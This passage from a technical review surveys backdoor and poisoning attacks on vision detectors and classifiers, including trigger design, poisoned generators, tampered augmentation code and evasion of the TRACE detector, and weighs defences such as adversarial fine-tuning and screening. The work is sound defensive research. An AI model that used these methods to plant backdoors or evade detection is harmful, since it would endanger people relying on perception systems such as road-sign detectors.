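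In many of these runs, the detector assigned the attacker's label to clean images about as often as to images with the patch, or more often. It had probably learned the label from the mislabelled vehicles themselves. Backdoor tests should therefore also count how often the attacker's label appears when no trigger is present. With 20% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) on YOLOv10 never exceeded 10%.

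### Poisoned data and disappearing objects

Making a detector miss an object is harder than making it mislabel one. The untargeted backdoor attack (UBA) puts triggers on objects and shrinks their boxes to zero size. Align puts triggers in the background and leaves the labels unchanged, so the detector learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. Dunnett and colleagues' BadDet+ also changes the training process by penalising the detector whenever it confidently recognises an object that carries the trigger. The table gives the percentage of triggered COCO objects that each detector missed.

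| Attack | What the attacker controls | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align | Images | 33.36 | 38.23 | 32.16 |
| Align, random trigger sizes | Images | 55.24 | 61.94 | 79.92 |
| UBA | Images and labels | 28.65 | 44.36 | 97.89 |
| UBA, boxes deleted instead | Images and labels | 35.13 | 39.65 | 97.43 |
| BadDet+ | Images, labels and training loss | 96.95 | 98.46 | 97.60 |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is not enough for a disappearance attack. The results for FCOS and Faster R-CNN fit that conclusion, but both versions of UBA hid more than 97% of objects from DINO even though the attacker did not control training. DINO's clean mAP also fell from 50.4 to 41.58 with the original UBA and to 38.01 with the version that deletes boxes. A team might notice this loss if it knew what score to expect.

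The likely reason for the general difficulty is that a detector makes a very large number of predictions per image, nearly all of them background. Deleting the box of a triggered object turns a few more predictions into background examples, and their effect on training is small among so many others. More poison did not solve the problem in Dunnett and colleagues' tests on road signs. Higher poisoning rates made UBA more successful but lowered clean mAP, and no rate brought it level with BadDet+. (UBA's rate is a share of objects, whereas BadDet's is a share of images with one poisoned object each.)

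The BadDet+ figures apply to a team that outsources training or downloads a finished detector. The attacker chose the training pipeline, so the team cannot use augmentation to weaken the backdoor as it forms. The team can only augment images for later fine-tuning or transform images at inference. A team that trains its own detector on a supplier's images faces the weaker attacks in the table.

### Trigger size, position and viewing angle

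A sticker on a sign looks smaller from farther away, but the published tests of Align used a trigger of one fixed size in both training and testing. Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to 10% of the object's shorter side, with a minimum of 4 pixels and a maximum of 24. Align's attack success rate on FCOS fell from 55.98% with the fixed trigger to 33.35% with the scaled one.

Training with triggers of random size brought the attack success rate (ASR) for scaled triggers back to 55.23%. On DINO, the same change raised it from 32.15% to 79.92%. It also raised DINO's ASR for fixed-size triggers from 50.66% to 78.23%, so varying the sizes did more than correct a mismatch between training and testing. However, DINO's clean mAP fell from 44.09 to 38.49.

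The trigger's position matters at least as much. In one experiment, *DETOUR* trained a DETR detector with a trigger in the top-left corner, then moved the trigger to 144 places across the image. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 3.6% to 4.4%, depending on the trigger's size. Within an 80-pixel square near the corner, it was 12.8% for a 10-pixel trigger and 51.3% for a 50-pixel one. The ASR peaked at 87% when the trigger was the same size as in training, and fell when its size was changed at inference. Shifting or rescaling incoming images would probably disrupt a backdoor like this, as it did with corner triggers in classifiers.

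*DETOUR*'s own attack avoids this weakness. Its trigger is a mug, photographed from several angles and inserted into training images at several sizes and positions. *DETOUR* reports a 36.62% improvement in attack effectiveness, and a 70.81% improvement in the average over positions. A mug is also a semantic trigger, the kind DeepSweep excludes, and it does not look out of place in a photograph of a kitchen or an office.

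Dunnett and colleagues tested trigger placement on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset. They trained some detectors with the trigger at set positions on the signs and others with it at random positions, and tested each in the same way. They then tested the detectors on photographs of signs with real triggers attached. The table gives the percentage of signs that disappeared.

| Attack and detector | Set positions | Random positions | Real triggers, after training on set positions | Real triggers, after training on random positions |
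|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBA, FCOS | 61.91 | 32.79 | 15.37 | 13.32 |
| UBA, YOLOv5 | 65.32 | 22.63 | 38.05 | 20.93 |
| UBA with deleted boxes, DINO | 94.40 | 87.22 | 70.28 | 71.69 |
| BadDet+, FCOS | 93.77 | 83.68 | 59.59 | 62.25 |
| BadDet+, YOLOv5 | 92.95 | 87.08 | 65.56 | 68.80 |
| BadDet+, DINO | 97.75 | 92.31 | 85.16 | 76.75 |

Random placement weakened every attack in the table, UBA most of all. The attacks were weaker still with real triggers, since light, angle and printing change how a trigger looks. But an attack that hides 60% of real stop signs is still dangerous. In half of these cases, the backdoors in the random-position models worked at least as well on real triggers as those in the other models, although they had been weaker in simulation.

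The colour of the trigger made little difference. Dunnett and colleagues trained more FCOS and DINO models with green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares, and ASR ranged from 93% to 99%, compared with 84% to 93% for the blue square. They tested each model with the colour used in its training, so the experiment doesn't show whether varying the hue during training would weaken a backdoor.

### What the YOLOv5 results can show

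YOLOv5 seems the natural place to look for an effect of augmentation, because Ultralytics, which makes it, relies heavily on mosaic in its current software. Yet plain BadDet worked better on YOLOv5 than on any other detector in the road-sign tests. These are the results with the trigger at set positions:

| Detector | Attacker's class found | True class still found |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.25% | 34.46% |
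| Faster R-CNN | 95.74% | 85.74% |
| DINO | 94.05% | 5.77% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.57% | 3.14% |

With triggers in random positions, YOLOv5 still assigned the attacker's class to 93.25% of signs. With real triggers, the model trained on fixed positions did so for 82.08% of signs. BadDet+ did worse in both cases.

These numbers do not show that YOLOv5's augmentation helped the attack. Dunnett and colleagues trained the detector with its original repository but do not list the augmentations used in those runs. If mosaic was on, it did not prevent the backdoor. It is impossible to tell whether it made the backdoor weaker or stronger, because the detectors also differ in architecture, loss function and training code.

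Dunnett and colleagues attribute the result to how the detectors learn. They say YOLOv5 and DINO match one prediction to each object, so a false label's full effect falls on that prediction, while FCOS and Faster R-CNN spread it over several overlapping predictions. YOLOv5's loss also penalises even moderate confidence in the original class, whereas the focal loss in FCOS and DINO gives less weight to predictions that are already nearly right. This is plausible, but comparing four whole detectors can't separate the effects of matching, loss and augmentation. Training YOLOv5 with and without mosaic on the same poisoned signs would isolate mosaic's effect.

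### Repairing a detector with clean images

Dunnett and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors from their road-sign detectors by fine-tuning on 50 or 100 clean images, repeating each test with ten random sets. They used plain fine-tuning and a variant with sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights that still work well after small changes. The BadDet+ disappearance backdoor hid 84% to 98% of signs before fine-tuning and, in most cases, still hid more than 40% afterwards. Among the misclassification backdoors, BadDet generally survived fine-tuning better than BadDet+, except on FCOS.

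In classifiers, random crops and flips sometimes determined whether fine-tuning removed a backdoor. The detector tests kept the original training configuration throughout, so they don't show whether the same is true of detectors. They also used 50 to 100 images, far fewer than the 2,500 in the classifier tests.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, got much better results by fine-tuning on adversarial examples. The method assumes that a perturbation which fools a backdoored detector will often exploit the same weakness as the trigger. The defender doesn't know the trigger, or whether the attacker wanted signs to disappear or to change class, so the software looks for a perturbation that could do either:

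1. It picks an object that the detector finds correctly in the clean image, favouring those with high confidence.
2. It runs 30 PGD steps on the pixels inside that object's box, with a budget of about 8/255.
3. It trains the detector on the clean and the altered image, both with correct labels.
4. It adds a penalty, for the predictions matched to that object only, if the true class scores below the detection threshold or any other class scores above it.

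The perturbation in step 2 minimises a weighted sum of two losses. If τ is the detection threshold, $s_{oth}$ the highest score of any wrong class and $s_{max}$ the highest score of any class, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{mis}=\log\big(1+e^{\tau-s_{oth}}\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{dis}=\log\big(1+e^{s_{max}-\tau}\big).$$

The first falls as a wrong class approaches and passes the threshold, and the second falls as all classes drop below it. (The full method adds a term to the first, so that one wrong class dominates.) The weight on misclassification is

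$$g_{mis}=\frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}_{mis}}}{e^{-\mathcal{L}_{mis}}+e^{-\mathcal{L}_{dis}}},$$

and disappearance gets the rest. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a stop sign scores 0.8 for "stop" and 0.2 for "speed limit". The losses are 0.74 and 0.97, so misclassification gets 56% of the weight, because it is closer to success. Scores only run from 0 to 1, so at this threshold neither goal can ever get more than about two thirds of the weight. The software always pursues both to some extent.

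Dunnett and colleagues repaired FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO models with 500 clean images for PASCAL VOC and 100 for road signs. The standard repairs were pruning, the two kinds of fine-tuning, and pruning followed by fine-tuning. The table gives medians over the detectors, attacks and random samples.

| Repair | VOC: ASR | VOC: true class found | Signs: ASR | Signs: true class found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
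| Best standard repair | 94.5% | 15.6% | 65.3% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 16.3% | 67.6% | 3.7% | 86.1% |

Clean mAP fell by up to about a tenth. With a quarter of the clean images, the median ASR rose to 26.9% on VOC and 10.8% on signs, still far below those of the standard repairs with the full set. Results on signs with real triggers were similar, although the detector's success at finding the true class varied more.

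The penalty in step 4 accounts for much, but not all, of the improvement. Dunnett and colleagues report that it cut the median ASR by 67% on VOC and 80% on signs, which implies median ASRs of about 49% and 19% without it. Training on the altered images with the ordinary detection loss therefore beat the standard repairs by a wide margin. This is the best evidence here that altered training images can weaken a backdoor in a detector, but the alterations are adversarial perturbations computed against that detector, not random ones.

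Disappearance remained harder to repair than misclassification. After the full treatment, the median ASR for disappearance was 37.9% on VOC and 25.1% on signs, compared with 12.6% and 1.4% for misclassification. On signs, the penalty raised the ASR for disappearance from 13.8% to 25.1%. The tests used BadDet and BadDet+ backdoors, neither of which was designed to survive this repair.

### Checking images at inference

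Dunnett and colleagues tested the simplest transformation at inference, JPEG compression, on FCOS and DINO. No quality setting greatly reduced BadDet+'s success without also badly damaging clean mAP. At quality 25, their best setting for the misclassification backdoor, ASR was still above 60%. They did not first fine-tune the detectors on compressed images, the step that made DeepSweep's transformations usable on classifiers.

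*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses transformations to find triggers instead of removing them. Its method, TRACE, needs only the detector's output and consists of two tests.

The first test looks for triggers that create a false object. TRACE blends the image with about 30 different backgrounds at low opacity and records how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. A detector uses the surroundings to recognise many ordinary objects, so its confidence in a banana may fall when an image of fire is blended into the greenery around it. Its confidence in a false object comes from the trigger, so it hardly changes. Confidence in stop signs is also unusually stable because they all look alike, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures and ignores any that match.

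TRACE's second test looks for triggers that make objects disappear. A vanished object has no confidence to measure, so the test pastes a stop sign at many places in the image and measures the detector's confidence in the sign. That confidence normally stays high, but it drops when the sign is near a trigger and recovers when the sign covers the trigger completely.

Zhang and colleagues measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a trigger gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On COCO, TRACE averaged 0.90 for YOLOv5 over seven attacks, 0.85 for Faster R-CNN and 0.82 for DETR. Detector Cleanse, an earlier method for detectors, averaged 0.66, 0.63 and 0.64. TRACE did worst, scoring 0.75 to 0.82, when the trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella.

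The TRACE paper describes its method as resistant to adaptive attacks, but its figures don't support this. In the paper's experiment, an attacker who controls training adds a loss term that makes triggered and clean images behave alike in both of TRACE's tests. The table shows the results as the weight of that term increases.

| Weight on evasion | False object: AUROC, ASR | Disappearance: AUROC, ASR | Misclassification: AUROC, ASR |
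|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.942, 97.5% | 0.851, 89.3% | 0.929, 94.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.747, 84.3% | 0.576, 75.2% | 0.702, 81.0% |
| 0.0005 | 0.620, 73.3% | 0.594, 58.3% | 0.614, 68.1% |

Evasion made the attack somewhat less successful. But at the middle setting, TRACE detected the disappearance trigger only slightly better than chance, and the trigger still worked three times out of four.

TRACE is also slow. For each input, it runs the detector on 30 blended images and 50 with pasted stop signs. Video at 30 frames per second would therefore need 2,400 extra passes through the detector every second. In their work on repair, Dunnett and colleagues call the overhead of checking every input this way prohibitive. TRACE could still suit an offline review of recorded images.

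Training-time augmentation might interfere with the first test. Copy-paste and mosaic teach a detector to recognise objects in unfamiliar surroundings. Its confidence in ordinary objects should then vary less, making it harder to distinguish from its confidence in a trigger. This is a conjecture, but a team that uses both these augmentations and the test should check it.

### Screening the training images

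A team with access to the training set can check it for poisoned images before training. Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect to do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary COCO photographs, so it reconstructs unusual patches badly. AutoDetect averages the reconstruction error over every 25 × 25 pixel square in a 320 × 320 image and flags the image if the highest average is far outside the range for clean images. Setting that range for the military vehicles took only 99 clean images.

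With a colourful 25-pixel patch at a random position, AUROC was 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on PASCAL VOC and 0.941 on the military vehicles. Several methods for finding defects in factory products scored about 0.5 on COCO, probably because they rely on all normal images looking much the same.

AutoDetect works much less well on smaller patches. At its default setting, AUROC on COCO was 0.802 for a 20-pixel patch, 0.527 for 15 pixels and 0.503 for 10 pixels. Averaging over smaller squares raised the 15-pixel result to 0.831, but no setting did better than 0.632 for 10 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues question whether patches this small can poison a detector, but in their own attack on YOLOv10 with 30% of the images poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest ASR of any size, 39.4%. The mislabelled vehicles may account for some of that ASR, but BadDet+ also worked with triggers of 4 to 24 pixels.

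On PASCAL VOC, AutoDetect classified 95% of images correctly in a test where half had patches. If its error rate is 5% on both poisoned and clean images, then in a dataset of 10,000 images with 100 poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. A person can check those 590 images in a day, but five poisoned images would remain in the dataset.

Liezenga and colleagues did not retrain a detector on the screened images, so the effect on ASR is unknown. Screening might well defeat their attack, though, because it needed so many poisoned images. Even a training set with 20% poisoned images did not produce a reliable backdoor in YOLOv10. At the same error rates, discarding every image AutoDetect flagged would reduce the poisoned share of a training set from 40% to about 3%.

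## When augmentation spreads or strengthens an attack

Screening rarely catches every poisoned image, and augmentation then copies the ones that remain. Augmentation can also introduce poison into a clean dataset. A generator trained on poisoned data may reproduce the poison in new images, and an attacker can tamper with an augmentation tool that a team downloads.

### Copies of objects that carry a trigger

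Copying every image equally often doesn't change the poisoning rate. For example, when mosaic is applied to every training image, each photograph, clean or poisoned, appears about four times per epoch instead of once.

Copy-paste augmentation can raise the share of poisoned examples in a training set when a team uses it to add examples of a rare class. Suppose a set has 20,000 labelled signs, 40 of them level-crossing signs, and an attacker has put a sticker on 10 of those 40. If the team pastes in randomly chosen copies of the 40 until the set has 2,000 level-crossing signs, about 500 of them will carry the sticker. The poisoned share of the class stays at about 25%, but the poisoned share of all signs rises from 0.05% to about 2.3%.

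A pasted sign keeps its full label, unlike a blended one. Pasting also varies the size of the sticker, and random trigger sizes made one disappearance attack on detectors more successful. However, the evidence for this route is arithmetic, not a measured attack, and the extra clean copies might help the detector learn what the sign really looks like.

### A generator trained on damaged shapes

The best measurement of augmentation making poisoning worse comes from *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a classifier to tell apart two classes from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed 3D objects. They used 3,000 training files and 600 test files, split equally between the classes. Each file represented an object as a cloud of points, the kind of data a car's lidar sensor produces.

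To poison one class, they deleted a random half of the points from some of its training files and left the labels correct. The poisoning rate ran from 0% to 40%, apparently as a share of that class. In the augmented version, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the partly poisoned files. In a GAN, one network generates samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They then replaced all the real training files of that class with objects generated by the GAN. The other class, the test files and the size of the training set stayed the same. The figures are averages over five runs.

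| Poisoning rate | ASR, real objects | ASR, GAN objects | "Operational impact", real | "Operational impact", GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% | Not given | 9% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% | 4% | 13% |

At 40% poisoning, the F1 score was 0.93 with real objects and 0.79 with GAN-generated objects. Objects from a GAN trained on 10% poisoned files did slightly more harm than real objects at 40% poisoning.

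The attack success rate (ASR) is the increase in missed objects of the poisoned class, divided by all 600 test files. Only 300 of those files belong to that class, so the ASR cannot exceed 50%. The 17.6% is about 106 extra misses, or 35% of the class, and the 5.8% is about 35 extra misses, or 12%. Each version's ASR counts only misses beyond those it had without poison, so the gap is not simply due to the GAN's objects being worse than real ones.

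Lazrag and colleagues conclude that augmentation can increase the number of poisoned samples, but they don't report how many generated objects were damaged. The incomplete files may instead have made the GAN worse at generating every object in the class. With real data, 60% of the class's files stay intact at the highest poisoning rate, whereas damage to a generator can affect everything it makes. A team would more often add generated objects to real ones than use them as replacements, which should reduce the harm.

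The poison was also unusually mild. Dropping random points is itself an augmentation for 3D data, which may explain why the classifier performed so well with damaged real files. The experiment included no backdoor and no camera images. It demonstrates a risk of generative augmentation but provides little evidence about flips or CutMix, which don't learn a model of the dataset. The paper suggests that other augmentations might amplify poison in the same way but reports no tests of them.

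The "operational impact" figures add little evidence because they are calculated from the ASR rather than measured as a rate of wrong decisions by a car. The calculation uses a graph of a vehicle's components and functions, with the ASR as the starting probability of failure. The researchers set the probabilities linking functions to processes by hand, and derived those linking components from a driving dataset. The impact is always about three quarters of the ASR, so its threefold rise at 40% poisoning mostly repeats the rise in ASR.

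### Image generators that pass on a backdoor

A backdoored image generator can be harder to notice, because classifiers trained on its pictures may remain accurate. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, which make pictures by removing random noise in steps, on CIFAR-10. They added a trigger to all or half of the training images of one class and left the labels correct. They then trained classifiers on equal numbers of clean real images and generated ones.

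About 5% of the classifier's training images carried the trigger when the whole class was poisoned, and about 2.5% when half of it was. The table compares the ASR with that of the same attack placed directly in real images at the same poisoning rate.

| Trigger | 5%, real images | 5%, generated | 2.5%, real images | 2.5%, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal pattern | 96.80% | 99.61% | 91.43% | 76.30% |
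| LC (a simple, faint trigger) | 67.27% | 72.19% | 36.18% | 14.13% |
| Narcissus (fine detail) | 98.79% | 63.29% | 97.88% | 58.61% |
| COMBAT (fine detail) | 97.72% | 75.03% | 93.28% | 63.51% |

The generator reproduced simple triggers well but lost some of the fine detail. When only half of the class carried the trigger, every attack was weaker with generated images than with real ones. These generators therefore spread a backdoor but in most cases did not strengthen it.

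Clean accuracy did not reveal the poisoning, because it still rose by roughly as much as a team would have hoped. It was 93.8% with real images only, 94.53% with a clean generator, and between 94.15% and 94.39% with fully poisoned generators.

Large pretrained generators are harder to poison. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on images with the COMBAT trigger, the classifier's ASR was only 2.5%. Stable Diffusion compresses images before processing them, and its denoising tends to smooth away fine patterns. A redesigned trigger and training objective raised the ASR to 46.5%, and the sinusoidal pattern reached 63.7%, although these tests used stronger triggers at inference than in training. An attacker who only adds finely detailed triggers to another team's fine-tuning data may therefore achieve little. The higher figures apply to an attacker who publishes a finished generator.

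Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found a similar weakness when they added existing pixel triggers to generated images. They built the trigger into the generation process instead and reported an average improvement of 46.43% in attack success rate. They argue that a model learns to rely on a trigger when the rest of the image is hard to classify, and that generated images remain too easy. On one ImageNet subset, a clean model's average confidence in the correct class was 0.45 for triggered generated images and 0.33 for triggered real ones. On pet photographs, the figures were 0.30 and 0.29, so the explanation has little support there.

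#### Generated road signs

In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) built generators that occasionally add a small magenta square when a user asks for a particular class of road sign. The attacker needs no access to the generator once the victim has downloaded it. The researchers trained classifiers on 1,000 generated images per class, covering 43 classes of German signs and 40 classes of Canadian and US signs.

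In one version, the square appeared on pictures of other signs, which were therefore mislabelled. In another, it appeared on correctly labelled pictures. Each cell gives the ASR for a slower sampling method, then for a faster one.

| Version | German signs | Canadian and US signs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 98.5% / 79.0% | 86.9% / 96.5% |
| Correct labels | 28.4% / 17.6% | 64.4% / 28.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points. In the version with wrong labels, the generator added the square to between 6.2% and 18.4% of the pictures requested for one class, or roughly 60 to 180 pictures in a training set of at least 40,000.

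A third version was meant to make the classifier confuse only one class with one other. The square also changed its predictions for other classes, so Aiken and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't yet work for such narrow attacks.

Finding the backdoor by analysing the generator takes a lot of work. A tool called ELIJAH tries to reconstruct the trigger for one class at a time, and a person must then inspect 512 generated pictures per attempt. Five attempts at each of 43 classes would produce about 110,000 pictures.

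Looking at the training pictures takes less work. If 6.2% of a class carries a visible square, a random sample of 50 pictures from that class has a 96% chance of including at least one with the square, and sampling 50 from each of 43 classes means checking only 2,150 pictures. A less conspicuous trigger could still escape notice. These studies tested only classifiers, so they don't show how well such a trigger would survive in a detector's training set.

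Teams can easily download a harmful component without knowing it. *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) counts more than 1,100 versions of ControlNet, an add-on that makes an image generator follow an outline or depth map, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anyone can upload a version there with little or no verification. When the researchers poisoned 1% of the 1,000 images used to train a ControlNet, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen picture in 64% to 98% of tests, depending on the generator and dataset. They did not train a perception model on the pictures.

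### Backdoors in the augmentation code

An attacker doesn't need to alter the original images if the team training the model runs the attacker's augmentation code on them. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tampered with several kinds of augmentation and tested them on small image classifiers. The last column gives the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label.

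| Tampered augmentation | Dataset | Clean accuracy, normal | Clean accuracy, tampered | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45° | CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 94.66% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 94.37% | 100% |
| CutMix | CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 94.56% | 99.48% |
| GAN | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.25% | 83.30% | 99.65% |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | 83.83% | 79.10% | 95.77% |

In the simplest attack, the augmentation code changes an image's label whenever it applies a chosen operation, such as a 45-degree rotation. The trained model then gives the attacker's label to any image rotated that way. Adding more augmentation may not help, because a rotated image is still rotated after a crop or a blur. Comparing labels before and after the operation would expose the tampering, but this is harder with CutMix because the genuine version also changes labels.

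The GAN attack hides the backdoor in the generator's weights, where nobody can find it by reading the code. But it lowered clean accuracy by 16 points on digits and by at least 31 on a set of handwritten characters, and a team would probably notice drops that large.

The AugMix attack is subtler because every label is correct and every image is one that the genuine software could have made. The tampered code chooses the supposedly random mixing weights so that the training step resembles one on poisoned data. After ten epochs of clean training, ten such batches were enough to plant the backdoor. Rance and colleagues note that the attack takes noticeable extra time and that careful code inspection could reveal it. They demonstrated all these attacks on images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels and did not report finding a malicious library in circulation.

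### Augmentation in the attacker's hands

Attackers also use augmentation to make adversarial examples work on detectors they can't access. A perturbation computed on one detector often fails on another because it depends on peculiarities of the first. Computing a perturbation that still works after random changes to the image reduces this dependence.

*AugTrans* (Pandey, Mi and colleagues, 2026) adapted such changes to the objects in each image. Its transferred perturbations cut the mAP of a small YOLOv5 detector from 32.6% to 2.06%, while an earlier method that ignored the objects cut it to 8.6%. Keeping a detector's weights secret is therefore weak protection, and a release test should include perturbations made on other detectors.

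### Checking data, tools and generators

A team should screen the original files before augmenting them, as in the sign-detector workflow, and should also screen any data it uses to train its own generator. If it downloads a generator instead, the poison may first appear in the output, so the team should screen generated images as it would images from a new supplier, before it blurs, crops or mixes them.

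The workflow's source records should cover each pasted object as well as each whole image. The team can also limit how many copies it makes of any one object, so that a few altered signs don't dominate a rare class. A generated image can't be traced to a single source image, because the generator learned from its whole training set. The record should identify the generator file, the generator's training data, the requested class or prompt, and the random seed. If the training data turns out to contain poison, the safe course is to discard every image the generator produced.

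A team should install augmentation code from the official source at a specific version, check its hash and read the parts that change labels. A matching hash confirms that the file is the published one, but not that the publisher is honest. The team can also run the tool and a trusted copy on the same images with the same seed, then compare the outputs. A tampered AugMix would produce different blends, even if each looked legitimate.

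Comparing models trained with and without the generated data, class by class on real test images, would reveal damage like that in the 3D experiment. It would probably miss the diffusion backdoors, which barely affected clean accuracy. Two standard defences also failed on the classifiers trained by Lu and colleagues. Neural Cleanse did not flag them, and removing inactive parts of the network did not remove the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. Tests with planted triggers are still worthwhile, and they should include plain rotation, blur and colour inversion, because tampered code can turn any of these into a trigger.
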